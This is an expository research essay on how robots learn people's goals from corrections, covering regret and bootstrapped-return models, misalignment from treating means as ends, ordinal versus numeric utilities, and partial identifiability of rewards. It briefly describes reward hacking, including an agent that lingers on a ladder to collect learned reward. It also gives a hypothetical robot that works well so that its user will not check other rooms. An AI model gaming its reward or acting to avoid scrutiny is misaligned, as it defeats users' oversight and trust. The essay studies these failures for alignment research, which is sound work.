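The regret model assumes that people can tell good behaviour from bad, which they can do reliably only if they know the best policy. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and deliberately chose a grid on which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route. The regret model still did better than the competing model. But people often want an agent's help because they don't know the best policy.

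*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of how a robot can misinterpret a user's preference. The user wants the robot to reach treasure on a grid quickly, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. The user therefore prefers a move to the left. The robot knows that this move leads only to a dead end and assumes that the user knows this too, so it concludes that the dead end itself must be very valuable.

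The same thing can happen at the cupboard. Suppose the robot's gripper can't handle jars, so after emptying a cupboard of jars, it could only leave them on the floor. The user doesn't know this and says, "You should have emptied the cupboard." F is the only end state the robot can reach after emptying the cupboard, so if it uses the best-continuation reading with its own knowledge of what it can do, it concludes that u(F) > u(C). But the user was hoping for a tidy cupboard and didn't mean that.

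Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to give the user's expectations a separate term. They score a sequence of steps by its *bootstrapped return*:

sum of rewards + V(end)

This resembles the regret formula without the starting state, but V is now the user's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits the rewards and V together. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two artificial users both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed that the robot could pass through walls. Although they made different choices, the method recovered the same reward function from both. With short sequences that ended in different states, the method needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

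The method is also safer if the learner doesn't know how people choose. If people only add up rewards, the method can set V to zero everywhere and still recover the right reward function, whereas a learner that assumes people judge by regret may infer a very wrong one. But if people do judge by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals.

Corrections are a poor fit for this method. The score for a single step is its reward plus V of the next state, and a correction constrains only that sum, not the reward or V separately. In simulation, learning was faster when the compared sequences ended in the same state, because V then cancelled and the choice depended only on rewards. The two actions in a correction start in the same state but usually lead to different ones, so V usually doesn't cancel.

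An exception is when both actions end the task, as with "You should have sorted". The user could still be wrong about what sorting does, but not about what comes afterwards, because the task is over. Corrections near the end of a task are therefore the best evidence of what the user ultimately wants.

### Means treated as ends

If a robot ignores this problem and takes every correction as a statement about how good the next state is, it will learn to value states that the user wants only for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

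They then show how badly a small mistake of this kind can turn out. An agent moves through three states:

- a common state, worth 0 per step, which takes a long time to leave;
- a stepping stone, worth −1 per step, where the agent can stay as long as it likes;
- a goal, worth a large amount M, which sends the agent back to the common state.

Suppose that M is 100 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or just under 1 per step. Now suppose that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. By this measure, the cycle earns about 1 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent stays there forever and really gets −1 per step, which is the worst possible result. (In the original example, chance keeps the agent in the common state, but a corridor of 100 squares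 in a deterministic environment would have the same effect.)

One of their theorems covers choices between two transitions from the same state, which is the form a correction takes. It assumes that people choose by bootstrapped return with accurate expectations, while the learner models them as only adding up rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward of each state equals its *value*, apart from a constant. With longer sequences, the learned reward is instead a mixture of reward and value.

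At the cupboard, take again the user who values the tidy cupboard at 10, the hidden clutter at 5 and the contents left on the floor at 0, and who has said "You should have emptied the cupboard" and "You should have sorted". A robot that uses the next-state reading, and gives E and F the same utility because they look alike, arrives at this ordering:

u(T) > u(F) = u(E) > u(C)

The robot now comes to a cupboard full of jars that it can't sort. It can close the door or put the jars on the floor, and the floor is better according to its ordering. It will therefore empty every cupboard like this it finds, and each time the user will get a result worth 0 instead of 5.

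A robot using the best-continuation reading can at least detect that it can't rank C and F yet, so it can leave the door closed or ask.

A second problem arises if the robot can also wait among the contents and adds up its learned rewards over time. Sorting ends the task and stops the rewards, but waiting in E earns a reward at every step. Marklund and colleagues cite an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because it kept earning learned reward there for being about to succeed.

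If only the end of the task matters, an agent in a deterministic environment can do well by always moving to the successor state with the highest value, as long as it doesn't get stuck on ties. It runs into trouble when it treats these values as rewards and adds them up. Advantages are safer to use as rewards. According to Marklund and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Knox and others found that using exact advantages this way doesn't change which policies are best, although agents did poorly in practice when the advantages were only approximate.

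The robot can also make the opposite mistake. A user who has lost a key may want only to have the cupboard's contents on the floor. If the robot treats emptying only as a step towards sorting, it won't empty a cupboard that it can't sort, and the user won't find the key.

### When "should" isn't about the result

The interpretations so far all treat a correction as a judgment of states, either the next one or a later one. But people also use "should" for the right way to do something. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski calls this *normativity*, or correct behaviour, and argues that norms come from a complex negotiation between people and needn't be the result of maximising anything. The main example is language. A child who hears "You should have said 'went'" learns something about correct English, even though the listener may have understood "goed".

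If some corrections are of this kind, the state-based formalisation has several limitations. The simplest is that it cannot rank two actions with the same result. Suppose the robot kicks the cupboard door shut and the user says, "You should have used the handle." The door is undamaged and both actions lead to C, so the next-state reading gives u(C) > u(C). No utility function satisfies this, so the feasible set is empty. The other two readings fail in the same way, because everything that can follow one action can also follow the other.

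Including the past in the state can fix this, because "closed with a kick" and "closed by hand" become different states. But then the robot has to work out which parts of the past matter. The user may object to kicking doors, to kicking anything, or to noise after ten o'clock. And if every difference in how the robot behaved counts as a difference in state, the robot can't learn anything about the next cupboard from a correction at this one until it has some idea of which differences to ignore.

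Some norms do fit into a reward function, and *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) represents a set of context-specific norms this way. A robot in a simulated grid world learned from a teacher's instructions and evaluations to reach its goal with few norm violations. The teachers could tell it which rooms were acceptable to enter, but a rule about rooms is a rule about states, so it avoids the difficulty with the door.

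A utility function also lets the robot trade one thing off against another. If a kicked door lowers utility by 1 and a tidy cupboard raises it by 10, the robot will kick a door whenever that gets one more cupboard tidied. The user may have meant that it shouldn't kick doors at all.

Demski also wants people to be able to correct an agent's reasoning, because an agent can give a right answer for bad reasons. For example, the robot might empty and sort the cupboard perfectly, but only because it has worked out that a pleased user is less likely to check the other rooms. The user would object if they knew, but they wouldn't want the robot to have done anything different at the cupboard. They have no action b to name, so they can't express the objection as a triple (s, a, b).

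## Why can the agent do without numbers when the environment is deterministic?

The robot learns from a correction which outcomes the user prefers, but not by how much. If each plan leads with certainty to a single end state, and the user cares only about that state, the robot needs only the user's ranking of end states to choose well.

### A ranking is enough

Suppose the user ranks the tidy cupboard (T) above the hidden clutter (C), and C above the contents left on the floor (F). The robot works out which end states it can reach, picks the highest-ranked one, and follows a plan that leads there. It doesn't need to know how much better T is than C, because each plan leads to one end state with certainty.

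Let e(π) be the end state that policy π leads to. The best policy is the one with the highest u(e(π)). It stays the best if we replace u with g(u), where g is any strictly increasing function (g(x) > g(y) whenever x > y), because the end state with the highest u also has the highest g(u). For example, squaring utilities of 10, 5 and 0 gives 100, 25 and 0, and the robot should still empty the cupboard and sort.

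The same holds at every step on the way. The value of a state is the value of its best successor state:

V*(s) = max V*(f(s,a)), over the available actions a

Taking a maximum involves no adding or averaging, so applying a strictly increasing function g to the end states' utilities changes every best-continuation value in the same way and preserves the order of any two actions. On the best-continuation reading, a user with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for three end states would agree with the same corrections as a user with utilities of 100, 25 and 0. The robot can't use corrections to tell these users apart, but the same policy is best for both.

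Fürnkranz and colleagues likewise argue that an agent doesn't need precise utilities to act optimally. They treat ranking the actions as a compromise between two alternatives. Learning a number for every action gives the agent more than it needs, while learning only the best action leaves it without a second choice. With a ranking, a robot whose best action is blocked can try the next one.

### When sorting can fail

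Now suppose that sorting succeeds only with probability p, and that a failed attempt leaves the contents on the floor. If the user judges risks by their average utility, emptying the cupboard is worth p·u(T) + (1 − p)·u(F). Closing the door is still worth u(C) for certain. For a user who ranks the end states T, C, F, the robot should empty the cupboard only if

p > (u(C) − u(F)) / (u(T) − u(F))

The right-hand side depends on the sizes of the differences, and two users with the same ranking can have very different thresholds:

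| | u(T) | u(C) | u(F) | Empty the cupboard if p is above | Value of emptying at p = 0.5 | Value of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who barely minds hidden clutter | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| User who hates hidden clutter | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If p is 0.5, a robot that knows only the ranking has no basis for choosing. Whichever action it picks will be wrong for one of these users and leave that user 0.4 worse off.

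Even when outcomes depend on chance, the robot needs to know how much the user prefers one end state to another only if an action might turn out either better or worse than the alternative. If the user ranks the end states T, F, C from best to worst, emptying is right for every p, because the user prefers even a failed attempt to hidden clutter. If C ranks highest, closing the door is always right.

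Corrections can also reveal the sizes of utilities when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose u(T) is 1 and u(F) is 0, so that the threshold is u(C). If the robot closes the door when p is 0.7, and the user, who knows the odds, says that it should have emptied the cupboard, then u(C) is below 0.7. If the robot empties the cupboard on another day when p is 0.4, and the user says that it should have closed the door, then u(C) is above 0.4. Each correction shows only which action was better, but together they place u(C) between 0.4 and 0.7.

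Decision theorists usually define cardinal utility this way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) shows how a person can express magnitudes using only preferences between gambles. To state that W beats X by as much as Y beats Z, the person says that they are indifferent between a fair coin toss for W or Z and a fair coin toss for X or Y. If preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard conditions, they fix the utility function except for its zero point and its unit. Changing either does not change the threshold for p, whereas squaring the utilities would move it from 0.9 to 0.81.

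### Bad decision or bad luck?

These inferences assume that the user judges the robot's decision by the odds the robot faced, but a user who has just seen the result may judge the result instead.

With p at 0.5, the robot is right to empty the cupboard for the user who hates hidden clutter, but the sorting fails. The user looks at the heap on the floor and says, "You should have closed the door." Closing it would have given a better result, since hidden clutter is worth 0.1 and the heap is worth 0, but it would have been a worse decision, since emptying was worth 0.5 on average. A robot that takes the correction as a comment on the decision will conclude that u(C) is above 0.5, when it is 0.1.

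For a user who judges by results, Knox and colleagues use the regret formula from the delivery game, which for a single step is V*(s) − (r + V*(s′)), where r is the reward and s′ is the state that followed. For a user who judges by decisions, they use V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which averages over everything that could have followed. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has done well by the first formula and badly by the second. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that training or the design of the feedback interface can influence which way they judge.

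In a deterministic environment, r + V*(s′) equals Q*(s,a), so the two formulas always agree, and the agent doesn't have to work out how much of a correction was about luck.

### What could unlimited comparisons reveal?

The cupboard has only three end states. Knox and colleagues ask more generally whether comparisons could ever reveal enough about a person's rewards for an agent to act optimally. They imagine a person who compares every pair of action sequences of a given length infinitely many times. They call a model of the person's choices *identifiable* if every reward function that fits all this data has the same best policies as the person's true reward function.

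The regret model is provably identifiable, whether or not the environment involves chance and whether or not the person makes random errors. The proof uses only the person's ranking of action sequences. A sequence of optimal actions has zero regret and any other sequence has more, so the sequences at the top of the ranking are exactly the optimal ones, and they show which actions are best in each state. For this to work, the person must judge decisions rather than results and know the best continuation. The proof also requires all the comparisons, some of which users never make through corrections.

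The model in which people add up rewards isn't identifiable in general, and one counterexample depends on chance. An agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to win or lose, where losing is worth −10. The risky action is better than the safe one if winning is worth 11, for an average of 0.5, and worse if winning is worth 9, for an average of −0.5. In both cases, a person who compares results without making errors ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so no number of such comparisons will show the agent which action to take.

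Knox and colleagues also give a counterexample that involves no randomness. The following numbers fit their construction. An agent can end its task immediately, with a reward of −3, or go to a neighbouring state and end the task from there, with a reward of −1 for each of the two moves. The longer route is better, with a total of −2. If the reward for each of those two moves were −2 instead, the total would be −4 and the agent should end the task immediately. A person who compares single moves only by their rewards gives the same answers in both cases, because ending the task immediately is the worst single move in each.

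Even if the person's errors carry information about sizes, the agent can't learn how much the person cares about later steps from single-step comparisons of rewards, because these don't depend on the discount factor γ. The comparisons also stay the same if the same constant is added to every reward, even though this can change which behavior is best. If an agent gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 makes this +1, and the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments.

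In a deterministic environment, ordinal information is enough if the user's corrections are about the best continuation. Such corrections already include the trade-off between the next step and later ones, so the robot can choose the action that ranks highest. If the corrections are about the next step alone, the robot has to make that trade-off itself, so it needs to know how much better one step is than another.

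### When the route counts

Sizes can also matter because the user cares about what happens along the way. Suppose the user looks at the cupboard once a day and adds up how good each day was. The robot can leave the clutter hidden on both Monday and Tuesday. Or it can empty the cupboard on Monday, leave everything on the floor overnight and finish the sorting on Tuesday. Both plans have certain results, but the second is better only if

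u(F) + u(T) > 2u(C)

Dividing by two gives the condition for a gamble with p at 0.5, so a plan with one bad day and one good day requires the same information as a coin toss between them. The agent should choose the closed door for a user who barely minds hidden clutter and the day of mess for one who hates hidden clutter, though both users rank the three states in the same order. More generally, the share of tidy days has to exceed the user's threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, one day of mess is worth it only if more than nine tidy days follow, while with a threshold of 0.1, a single tidy day makes up for eight days of mess.

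In principle, the robot could still avoid numbers by learning a ranking of whole histories, since a deterministic plan produces only one history. But if the cupboard can be in any of three conditions each day, there are about 200 trillion possible histories over 30 days. Additive rewards replace this ranking with three numbers, one for each condition. This is convenient for long tasks because the robot can add up the numbers to rank histories that nobody has compared.

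An agent also needs to know how much better one option is than another when one policy has to serve many situations. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) study language models, which answer many different prompts. A change in training might correct a factual error in the answer to one prompt but worsen the style of the answer to another. They prove that no algorithm can systematically find the model people like best from ordinal comparisons of answers alone, because such comparisons don't settle these trade-offs. They then collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers. Training with these judgments gave better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than ordinal methods did.

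A household robot could face the same difficulty even in a deterministic environment. Suppose its camera can't distinguish tins from glass jars, and the user wants cupboards of tins emptied but cupboards of jars left closed. The robot has to treat both kinds of cupboard the same way, so it needs to know which mistake is worse. The result that a ranking is enough assumes that the robot can choose the best action separately in each state.

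### What each signal gives the agent

| | Numeric reward | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a difference | included, if the user keeps to one scale | missing |
| Trade-offs between steps | the agent adds up the rewards | the user has to have made them already |
| A better action | the agent has to find one by trying | the user names one |
| What the user needs | a consistent scale | knowledge of a better action |

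A reward lets the user criticise an action without knowing a better one. Someone who can't cook can still give a robot −3 for a bad dinner. Some rewards don't require a user, because a machine can measure them directly. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention the time people spend waiting for a lift and the distance covered by a robot learning to walk. Replacing these numbers with a ranking would discard useful information.

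A single reward means little without others to compare it with. A score of −3 is bad if the other actions would have earned 0, but good if they would have earned −10. A robot with 30 available actions may have to try many of them to find out whether its score was good, and some of those trials may break things. If the user corrects it, the robot can instead try the action that the user named.

Rewards also require the user to score consistently. If a user gives −3 for a closed door on Monday and −3 for a broken vase on Tuesday, the robot will treat the two as equally bad, whatever the user meant. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related risk, reward hacking, in which an agent collects high rewards through behaviour its designers didn't want. They argue that designers who specify only an order have less to get wrong, and that a mistake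 in an order is easier to fix than a badly chosen number. A wrong order can still do damage, as when the robot learned to put jars on the floor.

### The case against numbers

The objections are strongest where people refuse to put a number on something. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss a study by Zhao and others that used reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy. The study gave a patient's death a reward of −60, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call rather arbitrary. Its reward function needed eight scores and four thresholds in total, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results. Zap and colleagues add that with any finite penalty for a death, enough cured patients can make up for one who dies.

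Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real numbers can't represent some orderings at all, so the problem isn't only choosing the right number. For example, a robot surgeon's possible mistakes might form an endless list, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means a difference of at least some fixed positive amount r, then after n steps down the list the score has fallen by at least n·r, which eventually exceeds any finite number. Some mistake that the patient survives must therefore score worse than the patient's death.

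Real numbers can preserve the order in this example. The mistakes could have penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, while death has a penalty of 1. But the gaps shrink towards zero, so an agent would treat two seriously different mistakes as almost equally bad.

A very large finite penalty cannot always stand in for an infinite one. Alexander shows this with an example that uses rewards and two buttons. A red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the presses in between. An agent should always press blue. But if the infinite reward is replaced with 1,000,000, the agent does better by switching to red after press 1,048,576, because the next blue reward is more than a million presses away.

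Both examples require either infinitely many outcomes or unlimited time. A task with finitely many end states avoids the problem if only the ending matters, because anyone can number a finite ranking from the bottom up. How much the argument matters in practice also depends on whether people treat some outcomes as infinitely worse than others. A doctor who considered death infinitely worse than pain could never prescribe a drug with a one-in-a-million risk of death for a condition that was merely painful, but doctors accept such risks. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions rule out infinite differences because they require that if a person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

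Alexander suggests that agents could learn from preferences instead of rewards, or that designers could use number systems that contain infinite quantities. He considers the surreal numbers the most promising of these systems, but hesitates to call them practical.

### Which goals can a reward express?

Objections to numbers in general differ from objections to the rewards engineers normally use, which depend only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of action. It shows that such rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but not all of them.

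For example, someone might want a robot on a grid to choose any of the four directions and then keep to it. No reward that depends only on the robot's position and its move makes these four policies better than all others. If left is a good enough move in a given square for the policy that always goes left, and up is a good enough move there for the policy that always goes up, then a policy that mixes the two directions also does well.

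Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. They applied one to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Rewards could express more sets when the acceptable policies only had to be better than all the others, rather than also be exactly equally good.

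Bowling and colleagues set out exactly when a reward of this kind exists. The user's preferences have to satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions:

- the user can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good;
- the preferences don't go round in circles;
- mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which is better;
- every middling outcome has a break-even gamble between a better and a worse one.

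A fifth condition is that putting the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount factor, but may not reverse which one is preferred. The rule about keeping to one direction breaks this condition, because a first step to the left makes a future of going left better and a first step up makes it worse. When all five conditions hold, some reward function and discount factor match the preferences, and the reward function is unique apart from its unit.

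Using corrections doesn't by itself avoid this problem. Suppose the robot arrives at a square from the right and turns upwards, and the user says that it should have gone left. Later, it arrives at the same square from below and turns left, and the user says that it should have gone up. If a state is just a position, the robot has stored two contradictory triples. As with the kicked cupboard door, the remedy is to include some of the past in the state, here the robot's direction of travel. Removing the numbers without changing the state wouldn't have helped, and once the state includes the direction, a reward can express the rule too.

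Other goals break the conditions in ways that more memory doesn't always fix. Bowling and colleagues give the example of earning as much as possible while keeping the average of some other score at or above zero. A gamble that violates this limit can become acceptable when mixed with a safer outcome, so the third condition fails. A user might also be unable to compare two outcomes, which breaks the first condition.

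### Planning with a partial order

Fürnkranz and colleagues built their framework to allow for outcomes that a user can't compare. They start with a partial order over *trajectories* (complete sequences of states and actions), in which one trajectory can be better than, as good as, or incomparable to another. If the environment involves chance, a policy leads to a probability distribution over trajectories, so the next step is to compare these distributions without averaging any numbers.

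They do this with *stochastic dominance*. One policy dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce a result at least as good as that outcome. They use a version that also works when some outcomes can't be compared.

In the cupboard example, a ranking is enough when one action dominates the other. If the user ranks the end states T, F, C from best to worst, emptying the cupboard dominates closing the door for every p. If the ranking is T, C, F, emptying gives a better chance of T, but closing gives a better chance of at least C. Neither dominates unless p is 0 or 1, so the choice depends on how much the user prefers one end state to another, which the ranking doesn't include. In a deterministic environment, comparing two policies just means comparing their trajectories.

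An action is optimal in this framework if some policy that no other policy dominates would take it. Removing those policies and repeating the test gives the second-best actions, and so on. Fürnkranz and colleagues leave open when an agent can build a globally best policy from preferences between single actions. They also lack an ordinal counterpart to the Bellman equation, the standard formula for computing a state's value from the values of later states. For a deterministic task with a complete ranking of end states, the rule V*(s) = max V*(f(s,a)) is such a counterpart, because it works with ranks as well as with numbers.

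The first case study tests whether comparisons between imperfect actions are useful. A program had to balance a pole on a cart or drive an underpowered car out of a valley. It estimated the value of actions in simulation, using ordinary numeric rewards. One version learned from a state only if one action was clearly better than all the others. Another learned from every pair of actions with a clear difference, even if neither was the best. The table shows the share of sampled states from which each version could learn something.

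| Task | Needs a clear best action | Uses any clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 actions | 59% | 74% |
| Pole, 9 actions | 27% | 78% |
| Car, 3 actions | 32% | 45% |
| Car, 9 actions | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the version that needed a clear best action succeeded less often, while the version that used pairs kept roughly the same success rate. This supports learning from remarks that mean only "better", since a user can make them in states where no single action stands out. However, the experimenters added random noise to every action, so the environments weren't deterministic, and the comparisons came from simulations instead of people.

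The second case study uses chemotherapy again, but without the −60. Simulated patients received one of four doses each month for six months. A higher dose shrank the tumour but raised toxicity, and both a large tumour and high toxicity made death more likely. A course of treatment the patient survived was better than one in which the patient died. If the patient survived both courses, one was better only if it was at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity. Otherwise the two were incomparable. They were also incomparable if the patient died in both.

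The program learned from 1,000 simulated patients, and the experimenters tested its policy on 200 new ones. They compared it with four constant-dose policies and one that chose doses at random. The learned policy had a lower death rate than all five, and the differences were statistically significant. No random mixture of the constant doses could match it on both tumour size and toxicity, though such a mixture could beat the random policy. But the comparison didn't include the policy that Zhao and colleagues had learned with numeric rewards, so it doesn't show that doing without numbers led to better treatment.

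The method also implicitly counts every win equally, whatever its size. To compare two doses, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments and preferred the dose that won significantly more often. Zap and colleagues use a similar rule, which scores an action by its chance of getting a better-ranked result than a randomly chosen alternative. In the cupboard example, with the ranking T, C, F, this chance is p for emptying. The robot would empty the cupboard whenever p was above 0.5, though the right threshold is 0.9 for one user and 0.1 for the other. Zap and colleagues designed their method for deterministic transitions, where it performed about as well as numeric rewards on several standard test problems.

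## What stays ambiguous however many corrections are given?

Suppose the user is always truthful, always compares actions by assuming the best continuation after each, and has unlimited patience. The robot tries every action in every state, and the user eventually names every action that would have been better. The robot then knows how the actions rank within each state, which is enough to act optimally. But it may still know little about how the user ranks the end states, because a correction only compares actions available in the same state.

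### Two outcomes the robot never chooses between

The corrections "You should have emptied the cupboard" and "You should have sorted" show that the user ranks T highest, but not how the user ranks C against F. No further correction can show this, because the robot never has to choose between C and F. It can reach F only from E, and once it is in E it can no longer end the task in C.

Some users don't leave this gap. A user who ranks the end states C first, then T, then F would tell the robot that it should have closed the door. If the robot emptied the cupboard anyway, the user would tell it that it should have sorted. These two corrections put C above T and T above F, which is the complete ranking.

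Not knowing whether C or F is better does no harm while the robot can sort, because T is best either way. It matters at the cupboard of jars that the robot can't sort, and the robot won't have learned which is better even from years of corrections at other cupboards.

### A knockout tournament

In a larger task, corrections work like a knockout tournament between end states. Suppose the robot makes three two-way choices in a row, and each sequence of choices leads to a different end state, eight in all. The robot makes its last choice in one of four states, and corrections in each of these compare two end states. In each of the two states before those, corrections compare two of the winners, and at the start they compare the two finalists. Further corrections only repeat these seven comparisons.

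Eight end states have 40,320 possible orderings. Each comparison is between the winners of two equally large branches, so it rules out half of the remaining orderings. After seven comparisons, 315 remain.

The corrections identify the user's favourite end state but not the second favourite, which could be any of the three that lost directly to the favourite. Of the 315 orderings, 180 have the losing finalist in second place, 90 have the favourite's semi-final opponent, and 45 have its first-round opponent. If something blocks the way to the favourite, the corrections don't determine which of these three the robot should aim for.

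The arrangement of the choices matters as well as the number of end states. If the robot could choose directly between all eight end states from a single state, the user could compare every pair, and the robot could learn the complete ranking. Suppose instead that the robot passes through seven states in a row, and in each one it can either go on or stop in an end state reachable only from there. If the user's favourite is at the far end, the user will always say that the robot should have gone on. The robot learns only that the favourite beats the other seven, which leaves 5,040 possible orderings. If the user likes the earliest exit best, the next exit second best and so on, corrections at the same seven states leave only one possible ordering.

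### Every reward function that fits

If the user also cares about what happens along the way, the robot has to learn a reward r(s,a) for each step. If it adds these rewards up with a discount factor γ below 1, we can write down every reward function that fits the corrections.

Start with any numbers Q(s,a) that put the actions in the right order within each state. For each action, define

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ max Q(f(s,a),·)

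where the maximum is over the actions available in the successor state, and counts as 0 if that is an end state. Moving the last term to the other side gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max Q(f(s,a),·)

This is the Bellman equation for best-continuation values. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, it has only one solution, so the numbers we started with are the best-continuation values for r. They put the actions in the right order, so r explains every correction.

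Conversely, any reward function that explains the corrections has best-continuation values in the right order, and the formula recovers the reward function from those values. The feasible set therefore contains exactly one reward function for each suitable Q. With 100 states and four actions in each, Q has 400 values, and the corrections determine only the order of the four values within each state.

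With γ at 0.9, these three reward functions for the cupboard all explain the corrections "You should have emptied the cupboard" and "You should have sorted".

| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty the cupboard | 0.2 | 11 | 11 |
| Sort | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| Stop | 1 | −11 | −20 |

With each of them, emptying and then sorting is worth 2 in total and closing the door is worth 1. But with A, the robot gets most of its reward for sorting, while with B and C it gets a large reward for putting the contents on the floor and then gets a penalty for sorting them.

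To see what the corrections leave open, write V(s) for the value of the best action in s and regret(s,a) for V(s) − Q(s,a). The formula for r then becomes

r(s,a) = V(s) − γV(f(s,a)) − regret(s,a)

The corrections don't constrain V, and they constrain only the order of regrets within each state. A and B have the same regrets but different values of V in state E. C has the same V as B, but its regret for stopping is 10 instead of 1.

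Changing V while keeping the regrets the same is called *potential-based shaping*. It picks a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, with 0 for end states, and changes the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(f(s,a)) − Φ(s)

This lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. Reward B is reward A with a potential of 12 in E and 0 elsewhere. Under B, the robot gets 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 more for emptying the cupboard and 12 less for whatever it does next.

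All of this assumes that the robot knows γ. If γ were 0.5, the values behind reward A would give a reward of 1 for emptying the cupboard, instead of 0.2. People may also not discount by a constant factor per step. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate study the ambiguity that arises for agents who don't.

### When the world changes

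The three reward functions lead to the same policy in the original world, but not in two slightly different worlds. In one, sorting is impossible. In the other, the robot's battery runs out as soon as it has emptied the cupboard, which ends the task.

| World | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | empty, then sort | empty, then sort | empty, then sort |
| Sorting is impossible | empty | empty | close the door |
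| Emptying ends the task | close the door | empty | empty |

When sorting is impossible, emptying and then stopping is worth 1.1 with A and B, slightly more than closing the door, but −7 with C. The right choice therefore depends on how much worse stopping is than sorting, and the corrections only show that it is worse.

A and B agree there because removing an action doesn't undo the effect of shaping. When the battery goes flat, they disagree because an action now has a different consequence. The reward of 11 for emptying the cupboard included compensation for the later penalty in E, and the robot now gets that compensation without the penalty. It could avoid this if it knew how much of the 11 came from the potential, but it can't learn that from the corrections.

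*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the ambiguity is more severe when the reward may also depend on the successor state. In a deterministic environment, each action taken in a given state has only one successor, so corrections give no information about the reward for reaching any other state by that action. If the environment changes and the same action now leads elsewhere, the learned reward for that step could be any number. The theorem also covers stochastic environments and applies to any data that can be computed from the Q-values, which includes corrections on the best-continuation reading.

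A deterministic environment may also become random later, and the best policy may then depend on the person's attitude to risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) models a person who has a known reward function but an unknown attitude to risk, and who acts optimally given both. In a deterministic environment, the attitude to risk doesn't affect which policies are best, so the person's behaviour there can't reveal it. The paper also proves that an attitude to risk that fits the person's behaviour in one environment can give wrong predictions when the transitions change.

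### How much can any data reveal?

Researchers call this problem *partial identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data leaves more than one possible reward function. Skalse and colleagues compare many kinds of data by asking which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same. If these changes also leave the best policies the same, the ambiguity doesn't matter for an agent that only needs a good policy in that environment. Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states, unlimited data, and a person who chooses as the model describes.

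They don't analyse corrections of single actions, but two of their results show where such corrections fit in. For rewards of the form r(s,a) in a deterministic environment, the results are as follows:

- If the agent sees only which actions are best in each state, V could be anything, and so could the size of every positive regret.
- If the agent sees how often a person with a known β in the Boltzmann choice model takes each action, the frequencies reveal the exact regrets, and only potential-based shaping remains.

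Truthful corrections are in between, because they reveal the order of the regrets but not their sizes.

The robot could therefore learn more from a user who makes mistakes. In the case where only the ending counts, suppose that T is worth 3, C is worth 2, F is worth 0 and β is 1. A user who follows the Boltzmann model will favour emptying over closing about 73% of the time, and sorting over stopping about 95% of the time. Since the user makes more mistakes about C than about F, the robot can infer that C is closer in value to T and therefore better than F, which it could not have learned from a perfectly reliable user.

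But Skalse and colleagues warn that such conclusions depend heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing each choice many times.

The agent could also learn about the size of regrets from people who say how good their own behaviour is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study an agent that learns from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The agent keeps only the reward functions that are consistent with all the limits. A correction instead shows that the robot's action had some regret, without setting an upper limit on it. If the user added that stopping was worse than sorting by at most 2, the robot could rule out reward C.

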